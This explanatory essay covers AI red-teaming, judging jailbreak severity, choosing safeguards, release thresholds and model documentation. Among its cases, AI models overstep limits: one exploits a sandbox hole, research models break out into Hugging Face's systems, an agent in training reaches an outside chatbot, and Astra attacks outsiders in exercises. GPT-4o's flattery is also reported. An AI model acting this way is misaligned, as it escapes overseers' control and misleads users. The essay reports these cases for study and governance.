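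The host of a red-teaming event should decide what counts as a flaw before judging begins. According to a participant writing for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the organisers at DEF CON in 2024 asked for flaws that the model's documentation did not cover. The judges could then compare each report with that documentation.

The wording of testers' instructions strongly affects the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that changing the kind of risk named in the instructions altered the results about as much as changing the model under attack. But vague instructions also have a drawback. Ganguli and colleagues left theirs open to encourage creativity, and later acknowledged that they could have told testers that attacks involving code were possible.

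The choice of testers also affects the results. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, studied six early exercises that used experts, crowds or language models as testers. Crowds had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and looked for failures that were easy to trigger, so harder areas could go untested. Experts had much more time, and two of the exercises lasted six or seven months before release. Experts are also better at judging answers. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers asked the model for bomb-making instructions, and the researchers did not know whether those workers could tell a working recipe from nonsense.

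The host then decides how much access to give. Testing the finished product shows what an ordinary attacker would face, while testing the model without its surrounding filters shows what would happen if those filters failed. Some automated methods also require the model's internal parameters, which few developers of leading models will give to outsiders.

A sensible search starts broadly and then narrows to particular risks. Some organisations in Feffer and colleagues' study used a first round to decide which risks to pursue, while others stopped after one round. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2024) recommends automation to cover more ground but still calls the human element crucial.

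To learn whether a bad reply is part of a pattern, a tester repeats the prompt on the same version of the model and then varies the wording. A good record lets someone else repeat these tests. The platform in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) stores each finding with the prompt, the reply, a score for how fully the model complied, a severity level and a link to the whole conversation.

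Severity ratings help the host decide what to fix first. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that no agreed scale existed for jailbreaks, which are ways round a model's safeguards, and published a draft of one. Quartz (2026) lists its four criteria: how much capability the attacker gains, how broad the gain is, how easily somebody could turn the jailbreak into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it. The draft concerns hacking, so it won't help a host weigh a jailbreak against flattery or bias. Developers still rate the severity of flaws in their own models. During outside testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment that should have contained it, and read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low severity but still disclosed it.

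When the red team hands over a finding, it demonstrates the flaw and argues for how much it matters, and the host works with the team on a fix. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* describes this as normal in security and finds less commitment to it in AI. After the fix, someone has to rerun the original attack and variants of it. Majumdar and colleagues also recommend checking that the fix has not caused new problems. Since the failure is now known, it can become a fixed test for later models.

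### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

AI models now do much of this work, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows. For one test, attacker models wrote a fixed set of prompts that sought help with biological, violent or cyber attacks. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra could not do well just by having learned the patterns in one attacker's prompts. Astra refused at high rates, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often. But OpenAI notes that the attackers wrote the prompts to beat earlier models, so the gap probably overstates how much Astra has improved.

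Another test used attackers that read Astra's replies and changed tactics over several turns. The attackers had n attempts, and Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models on this measure, which is stricter than an average and closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve. The two measures differ greatly even for a very resistant model. In OpenAI's test of prompt injection, where a web page or file contains malicious instructions for an agent that reads it, the defence's average success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 1,000 times against a defence with the 99.79% rate would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

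OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests without the filters used in the real product, so the product should be harder to jailbreak. It also retried jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caveat to the alignment section that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### When a search finds nothing

A reproducible finding proves that a flaw exists. How much an empty search proves depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that a model has a certain flaw, and let d be the chance that the search would have found the flaw if it were there. After an empty search, the chance that the flaw exists is

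(1 − d) / (2 − d).

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain flaw, and red-teamers look for it without finding it. If their search would catch the flaw 90% of the time when it exists, the chance that the model has it falls to about 9%. If their search would catch it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 47%. Anthropic's crowd never tried attacks involving code, so the company learned nothing about such attacks from the 38,961 it collected.

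Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with safeguards against hacking, shows how hard it is to judge whether red-teaming has found a model's flaws. A public bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a wide range of requests, and only two narrower attacks succeeded. Within a few hours, however, UK AISI built a jailbreak that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, it had extended the technique to tasks with several steps, but not to complete, long attacks.

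Both results can be right, but someone who knew only about the bounty would have thought the safeguards stronger than they were. The bounty's attempts averaged 36 seconds each, so much of the effort probably went into quick tries. UK AISI warned against using its few hours to compare Fable 5's robustness with that of other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), Amazon researchers found another way round the safeguards within weeks of the release, and Anthropic temporarily suspended the model.

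Readers can make a rough estimate of d if a report on an empty search gives them:

- the version of the model, and which safeguards were on
- the threat model and the instructions to testers, word for word or at least in outline
- who the testers were, what they knew and who paid them
- their access to the model and the tools they used
- the number of attempts, the hours and the computing time, and how these divided among testers and topics
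- the areas that the team knew it had left out
- how the graders defined a success, and how often they agreed.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that run AI models) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That figure alone can mislead, because a long search can produce mostly variations of one idea, as happened with the question-writer that kept returning to invisibility. A reader would also need to know how varied the attacks were.

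It also helps to run the same search on a system known to be weak. Anthropic's automated attackers succeeded in 5.4% of tests against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. The low rate for Fable 5 is more believable because the same attackers found many failures in Opus 4.8. The tasks were mostly simple, though, so the comparison is weaker evidence about serious attacks.

### Theatre, and the system around the model

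In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, the red team found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. None led to a decision not to release the model. Developers made or proposed fixes but published so little about them that outsiders often could not tell whether they had worked. Only three exercises produced public examples of the harmful behaviour. Feffer and colleagues think red-teaming can be valuable, but that treating it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", which reassures people without protecting them much.

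The absence of cancelled releases is weaker evidence that red-teaming is theatre than it seems. The researchers drew their cases from public reports and news stories, and a company that shelves a model has little reason to publicise it. A developer that finds a flaw and repairs it has also used red-teaming properly, even if it still releases the model. The lack of evidence about repairs is a more serious problem, because outsiders need that evidence to tell whether red-teaming was useful or just for show.

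Feffer and colleagues also surveyed 104 research papers and found no agreed meaning of "red-teaming". Researchers used the term for typing prompts by hand, running automatic searches and tampering with training data. Of the papers, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that the researchers considered unacceptable in any setting, such as leaks of private information. Two companies could therefore both report red-teaming a model after doing almost entirely different work.

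They propose a bank of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise, including who will carry out the fix and how anyone will check that it works. They left testing the question bank to later research. They also suggest mixing staff with outsiders, since employees may never recommend blocking a release and outsiders usually can't block one. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) argues for public exercises with independent testers. That would reduce the conflict of interest, but testers limited to 50-minute turns would still have trouble with hard problems, as in any other rushed exercise with a crowd.

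Majumdar and colleagues object that red teams look at the model and miss the system around it. They want red teams to examine seven stages, from the first idea through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance to retirement, and to start by asking whether the product needs AI at all. For Kumma, the AI teddy bear, a test of the model would check whether GPT-4o talks to children about matches. A red team examining the whole system could have asked whether a toy for small children should hold open-ended conversations, and who would repeat the tests if FoloToy changed its chatbot supplier. They also propose shared channels for reporting flaws and continued monitoring for changes in behaviour after release.

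They make a good case for asking the wider questions. But Feffer and colleagues complain that the term "red-teaming" already covers too much, and this proposal would make it cover more. It would also make some findings harder to check. An engineer can rerun an attack to see whether a fix worked, but can't run a similar test on the judgement that a toy should not have been built.

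## Turning a test result into a safeguard

A red team's finding rarely determines what to do about the flaw. After FoloToy learned that its teddy bear explained how to light matches, it could have filtered the bear's answers, changed the model, limited the bear to reading stories aloud or stopped selling it for good. Each choice reduces the risk by a different amount and takes something different away from customers. Leaving a flaw alone can also be reasonable if it is minor and fixing it would break something more important.

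### The options

| Measure | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Make the failure rarer in every product that uses the new version | Guarantee that the failure is gone, or that nothing else has changed |
| Filter inputs or outputs | Block known kinds of content quickly, without changing the model | Catch what it doesn't recognise, or spare every legitimate request |
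| Restrict users or uses | Keep a dangerous ability from most people, or a weak model out of a critical job | Stop an approved user who is careless or dishonest |
| Add human review | Catch errors before anyone acts on them | Work when reviewers are rushed or have nothing to check against |
| Warn | Tell people when to be careful | Make them read the warning or follow it |
| Monitor | Find failures that no test predicted, and interrupt some of them | Undo harm done before the alarm |
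| Delay release | Buy time for other measures | Fix anything by itself |
| Withdraw | End further harm from a hosted product | Recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded |

When abuse is rare, filters mostly block legitimate requests. Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly blocking 0.1% of the rest. Out of 10 million requests, the filter blocks 90 of the 100 malicious ones and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so over 99% of what it blocks is harmless. A looser filter would block fewer legitimate requests but let more malicious ones through. Developers can avoid part of this trade-off by vetting some users, such as security teams, and giving them a version with fewer blocks.

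Every measure misses something, so developers usually combine several. This helps less when the measures miss the same things. Suppose a model's training fails to stop 10% of attacks and a separate filter also misses 10%. If the failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both, but if the same attacks defeat both, 10% do.

A combination of safeguards can also hide the failure of one of them. In October 2026 SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risks, examined an early variant of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that the model by itself rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, whereas every variant with the full production safeguards refused them all. Someone who tested only the finished product would have missed this. SecureBio reported the gap on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions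 a week later, and the new variant refused every request in the test even without the filters. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

### Repairing a model and limiting its use

OpenAI built GPT-6.2 Astra, so it could change the model itself. A deployer such as a clinic or a school can usually control only what goes into and comes out of the model, who may use it and for what, and who checks the results.

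Limiting what a product can do can be more reliable than repairing the model. A toy bear that only plays recorded stories will never discuss matches with a child, even if the underlying model might have. But a limit leaves the flaw in place for everyone else who uses the model, and it protects people only as long as the deployer maintains it. Deployers should therefore report flaws to the developer even after working around them.

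In January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary procedure for such decisions. In the first step, map, an organisation works out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. In the second, measure, it tests how often and how badly those things happen. In the third, manage, it ranks the risks, decides whether to reduce, avoid, transfer (for example to an insurer) or accept each one, and records what remains. A fourth function, govern, covers who is responsible for this work.

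In July 2024, NIST added a generative AI profile to its framework, with 12 risks and a little over 200 suggested actions. The framework's first steps are fairly easy to apply to invented facts, which the profile calls "confabulation". Managing them is harder, because NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. Two hospitals could follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about the same product.

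### Speech transcription in a clinic

Some doctors record their appointments and have software write up the conversation. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on more than 13,000 short clips of people with and without aphasia, a disorder that affects speech. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The researchers judged 38% of these passages to be of a harmful kind, for example because they added violence or a false association. Whisper invented text more often in clips with long pauses.

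OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in high-risk settings, but companies built medical products on it. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that one of them, Nabla, erased the original recordings for data safety.

Imagine a group of clinics that makes 10,000 recordings a month. In the mapping step, the clinics would identify the risk that a later doctor might rely on an invented symptom or dose. In the measuring step, they would start from the study's rate of 1%, which gives 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 transcripts a month with invented text. The table shows how many of these would remain under three arrangements. The monthly volume and the share caught by each arrangement are illustrative.

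| Arrangement | Share caught | Faulty transcripts left each month |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 100 |
| Review against the recording | 80% | 20 |
| Review after the recording has gone | 20% | 80 |

Without the recording, a reviewer can check the transcript only against memory and common sense. These would probably be enough to catch "hyperactivated antibiotics", a treatment that Whisper once made up, but not a real drug that the doctor never mentioned. The errors that reviewers miss will tend to be the believable ones, so the 80 left in the last row could do more harm than 80 errors picked at random.

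Reviewing every recording would also take 500 hours a month at three minutes each, or about six hours for each error caught. The clinics could save much of that time by reviewing only recordings with long pauses. If those made up 20% of the total and contained 60% of the errors, reviewers would catch 48 errors in 100 hours, or about one every two hours, but 52 errors would get through instead of 20. Cutting out silences before transcription might prevent some of the errors, and a deployer can do that without changing the model.

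The 1% rate is doubtful for this estimate because it applies to short clips, and an appointment is much longer. If a ten-minute conversation behaved like 60 independent ten-second clips, the chance of at least one invention would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. That is probably too high, because errors cluster in difficult recordings, but the monthly total could still be well above 100.

Newer systems appear to do much better. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that, in its own test with background noise and silences, an updated transcription model invented text about 90% less often than the second version of Whisper. If the clinics saw the same reduction, they would have 10 faulty transcripts a month without review, or 2 with it. But a developer's test with noise may be a poor guide to the error rate for patients who are old, ill or speaking a second language, so the clinics would have to measure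 the rate on their own recordings. By the rule of three, they would need to check about 3,000 recordings and find no invented text to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

Erasing the audio would weaken the review and make that measurement impossible, but keeping it forever would expose patients if someone stole it. A sensible compromise is to keep each recording until the doctor has approved the note and, with the patients' consent, to keep a random sample somewhat longer for testing.

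### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can repair its model, but it may also dismiss a warning it should have acted on. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more flattering. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the release happened.

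The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, and had experienced staff talk with the model. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a release. It had no launch test for flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Finally, it gave the update to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version.

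The automated results looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, though they did not name flattery as the problem. OpenAI relied on the numbers over these impressions and launched the model.

The trial was a poor check for this particular flaw. Training had rewarded the model for pleasing users, and the trial measured whether users were pleased, so a flattering model would do well in both. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the same result. The testers' vague unease was more useful because they were comparing the model with what OpenAI wanted it to be.

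OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the affair, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a short-lived flaw could reach a great many of them.

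Afterwards OpenAI said it was adding tests for flattery to its launch process. It promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers and fuller notes on each update, including known limitations. These changes are sensible, but staff must still decide how much unease is enough to stop a launch. Restoring the old version also did not end GPT-4o's flattery, as Kumma's conversations later that year suggest.

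### Thresholds and release in 2026

Developers of the most capable models now try to decide in advance which findings should trigger which measures. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of these policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, lists commitments to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards are ready. OpenAI's policy has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

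OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two conditions, either of which makes a model Critical for hacking. The first is that the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. It scored 100% on a benchmark in which models exploit known flaws. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. While working on them, the model found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a protected browser and gained full control of a protected operating system.

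OpenAI's response used most of the measures in the first table. The company delayed parts of the development, trained Astra to refuse more reliably and set a stricter standard for accounts it considered risky. It added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and can stop its actions, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned customers that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defending computer systems. It announced the rating on 1 September 2026 and released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

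OpenAI can therefore release a model rated Critical, but it must first decide that its safeguards are sufficient, and some of the evidence for that decision now looks weaker. OpenAI had tested whether Astra would attack surrounding systems when its assigned task was very hard or impossible. Astra never tried, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of tests. But in the simulated hacking exercises that the UK AI Security Institute published in October, Astra attacked outsiders far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Customers can't tell from either result how Astra would behave on their own systems.

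GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, and rates both Critical for hacking, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI released both models the day it published the card.

### Decisions before release

Safeguards on a public product do not protect against a model still in the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach.

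OpenAI has since divided a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff and release to customers. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the safeguards at each stage. Before a model moves to the next stage, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop the training or withhold the model. During research it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust training alone to make a model behave. When staff use a model for work, they give it access to the internet and the company's own code, so the model's own conduct matters more at that stage.

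OpenAI changed these safeguards after a second escape. On 20 September an AI agent in training used a badly configured internal network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took about two and a half hours. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent points in the network. Software now stops a job if a model reaches the internet, and a central control can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

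OpenAI also wants developers to justify risky training in writing before they continue it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. The aviation and nuclear industries already use safety cases. A safety case for the training run in September would have had to show that no route led from the training environment to the internet, and someone looking for gaps in that argument might have checked the faulty service. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability can bring unpredicted behaviour, which may invalidate an argument that was sound for the previous model.

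In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would hold back general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse, which it considers too weak (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The hold prevents harm from the new models while it lasts, but it also keeps them from people who would have used them well, and it does not reduce harm from models already on sale.

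### Who decides what is safe enough

In all these cases, the company that gains from a release also decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

The standard is loose. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet laws in California and the EU, counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. Its rules for accepting such a risk refer to probability and safety margins but give no maximum probability. Two executives could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same model in good faith, if one would accept a chance of one in a thousand and the other only one in a million. The company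 must document its reasons, but this helps later investigators more than it constrains the decision.

Cost can push that judgement towards release. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported that new monitoring would add about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI was rewriting its framework as Astra approached the Critical threshold. Published commitments may also fail to restrain a company. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control.

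Developers do sometimes act against their commercial interests. OpenAI could have used the rewrite to keep Astra below the threshold, but two weeks later it declared that the model had crossed it. It also stopped some training for weeks, and Anthropic is giving up sales while it holds back new models. Developers also know their models best, so an outsider could easily make worse decisions. Amodei adds that good practice can spread, because job candidates and customers favour companies that behave responsibly and competitors then copy them. His essay's evidence for this is mostly his own experience of recruiting.

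Amodei also concedes that competition drives a "race to the bottom", and proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees about the race but doubts that the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

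Karpf's objection holds even if Amodei is sincere. A sincere executive can still misjudge a risk when the company's income depends on the answer, and may find it harder to withhold a product once a rival has released a similar one. Outsiders can also accept a company's conclusion but still find fault with its reasoning, as METR did in October 2026 when it agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its models was low but found the supporting report inadequate. Self-interested decisions would be easier to detect if companies published their maximum acceptable risk before seeing test results, and let someone with no stake in the release check whether a model meets that limit. Both measures would strengthen Anthropic's hold on new models, which the company can otherwise end whenever its own staff judge the filters good enough.

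## Documents that tell deployers about a model's limits

When a developer releases a model that still has flaws, its customers have to deal with the remaining risk. A clinic can know to check the transcripts of hesitant speakers more closely only if someone tells it that Whisper tends to invent text during long pauses. Developers pass on such information in documents that range from one page to more than a hundred. Most of these documents derive from a format that researchers, nearly all at Google, posted online in October 2018.

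### The model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that developers release every model with a one- to two-page record. At the time, biases in commercial systems were discovered only after they had harmed people. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition software failed to detect her face, and she then helped show that such software made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers would have learned very little about these errors from the documentation, if there was any.

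The proposed card has nine sections.

| Section | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, its version, type and licence, and where to send questions |
| Intended use | The tasks and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that could affect performance |
| Metrics | How the developer measured errors, and why it chose those measures |
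| Evaluation data | What the developer tested the model on |
| Training data | The same for training, as far as the developer can share it |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps taken against them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing and further advice |

Mitchell and colleagues wanted results for combinations of characteristics because testers who look at one characteristic at a time can miss a problem. They gave the example of a failed 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory jobs. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so no one could tell from the figures for women or for Black people that Black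 women had no chance of a job.

However, testing combinations of groups leaves few test cases for each one. If a tester divides 3,000 photographs evenly by two sexes, four age groups and six skin types, each of the 48 combinations gets about 62. Even if the model makes no mistakes on one combination, the tester can conclude from the rule of three only that its error rate for that combination is below about 5%. Mitchell and colleagues therefore asked for confidence intervals alongside the results.

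One example model card describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. The card lists intended uses such as adding cartoon smiles to pictures or finding the cheerful photos in an album. It rules out using the program to judge emotion, because the people who labelled the photographs judged by how a face looked, which may differ from how the person felt.

The card gives four kinds of error rate by age and sex, all between roughly 4% and 14%. The program missed a larger share of men's smiles than of women's. Its false discovery rate, the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong, was also much higher for older men. This rate matters most to a deployer that acts on those labels, while the share of missed smiles matters more to one that wants to find every smile.

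The false discovery rate depends on the photographs as well as on the program. Let π be the share of a group's photographs that show a smile, t the share of smiles the program catches, and f the share of unsmiling faces it mistakes for smiling ones. Then

false discovery rate = f(1 − π) / [f(1 − π) + tπ].

Suppose a program detects 90% of smiles and wrongly labels 5% of unsmiling faces as smiling. If half the test photographs show a smile, about 5% of the faces it labels as smiling are not. If only a quarter do, the figure is about 14%. This error rate, called the false discovery rate, can therefore be higher for a group that smiles less in the test photographs, even if the program is equally good at reading every face. This is a good reason to publish several error rates, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

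The card also records that it has no results by race or skin type, because the photographs came from a public collection of celebrity pictures without labels for either. A deployer reading this would know it had to run its own test.

Mitchell and colleagues' other example, a program that scores comments for toxicity, shows why a card needs a version number. Version 1 performed badly on text containing the words "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". After its developers worked on the bias, version 5 treated these terms more equally. A card for version 5 would mislead the operators of a website still running version 1.

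A developer can also mislead readers on purpose. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's quality depends on its writer's integrity, and doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones. They recommended outside audits and adversarial testing in addition to cards.

### From model cards to system cards

Model cards suit programs with one job, but a chatbot has too many intended uses for a short list, and its behaviour in a product also depends on filters, standing instructions and tools. Developers therefore began to describe the whole system. Meta published a system card in 2022 for the software that ranks Instagram posts, and OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, crediting both model cards and earlier system cards as inspiration. OpenAI's card compared answers from an early version of GPT-4 with those from the launched version to show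 what the safety measures had changed.

System cards now typically add results from red-teaming and from tests for dangerous abilities, a description of the safeguards, and the developer's reasons for releasing the model. Much of what outsiders know about how GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks comes from its system card.

These cards are often more useful to researchers and regulators than to deployers. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 was 120 pages long, and a school that wants to know how often a model marks correct homework as wrong is unlikely to find the answer in such a document. The tested system may also differ from the one the school will use. OpenAI's jailbreak tests of Astra, for example, left out the product's filters. A deployer needs to know which safeguards were on during a test and which ones its own system will have. A deployer that adds its own instructions and documents has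 built a system that no developer's card describes.

### What developers fill in

Hugging Face made model cards a standard part of its website. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the site as of October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

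| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

In their model cards, developers wrote most about how they had trained the model and much less about where it fails, which deployers need to know. Over time, the share of cards with a training section rose, while the share with a limitations section fell. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections included disclaimers, such as a statement that the model is not for clinical diagnosis. Such a disclaimer may protect the developer legally, but it doesn't help a clinic estimate how often the model will be wrong.

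Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, checked 132 model documents from companies, Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub against 22 questions. Only 32% described uses to avoid, and 35% discussed bias or ethics at all. Fewer than 10% explained how the developer had dealt with an ethical problem, and fewer than 10% gave measurements. Forty-five linked to an academic paper without summarising its main points. The researchers checked only whether information was present, so some of the answers they accepted may be wrong or useless.

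In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the 500 most downloaded open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) on Hugging Face. As of 11 January 2026, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had fields specific to safety, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists what users must not do with the model. These figures can't be compared directly with those of Liang and colleagues, who looked at every model on the site.

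The 75.2% figure may make the cards look better than they are. Chae and colleagues measured safety coverage partly by searching for keywords, and their list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers includes any word beginning with "capabilit". A card that praises a model's "coding capabilities" would therefore appear to mention these dangers.

They also found no meaningful link between a model's downloads and the number of such keywords in its card (R² below 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect prediction). The number depended more on who made the model, with Meta and Google using more safety terms than Alibaba did for its Qwen models. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues didn't count it because the cards don't mention it, and a deployer could easily miss it for the same reason. Customers evidently don't avoid models with thin documentation, so market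 pressure alone is unlikely to improve it.

Many developers also train a model partly on another model's output, which may pass on that model's tendencies and biases. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose this in any standard way. A deployer that buys a second model to check the first may therefore unknowingly choose one trained on output from the same source model.

The largest companies also vary in how much they disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about things such as training data, risks and how their models are used. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

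Part of the fall probably comes from changes to the index, since the 2025 edition revised the questions and added companies that the researchers had not scored before. Scores rose in 2024 because the researchers had asked companies to submit reports, and some disclosed new information in the process. This suggests that companies will publish more when someone asks them directly and then publishes a score. The index measures how open a company is about its model, so a company with a bad model can still score high.

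### Making a stated limit usable

Chae and colleagues call "may generate harmful content" a common and nearly useless warning. It applies to every language model, so it can't help a deployer choose between models or decide what to filter. A better warning describes the failure precisely enough for someone else to reproduce it.

Suppose a developer tests a fictional model, Example-4, for use in talking toys. The model's entry might look like this, with invented numbers.

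| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Explains to a child how to light a match |
| Conditions | The standing instructions describe the user as five years old. The tester asks about matches after at least 20 exchanges. English text, default settings |
| Measured rate | 18 of 600 conversations, or 3% (95% interval 1.9% to 4.7%). When the tester asked within the first five exchanges, 0 of 600 |
| Version | Example-4, release of 3 March 2026, without filters |
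| Mitigation | A filter that blocks instructions about fire. With it, 3 of 600 conversations failed |
| What remains | About 0.5% (0.2% to 1.5%). No tests of speech, other languages or conversations of more than 60 exchanges |

A toymaker can use this entry to estimate how often its toy would fail. Suppose it has sold 10,000 toys, each toy has one long conversation a day, and one child in 50 asks about matches late in the conversation. That makes 200 risky conversations a day, of which about six would go wrong without the filter and one with it. The company could also end every conversation after five exchanges, because the model never failed that early in the tests. Or it could decide that even one failure a day is too many and sell a toy that only reads stories. The company also learns from the entry that it must run its own tests with speech, since children will talk to the toy instead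 of typing.

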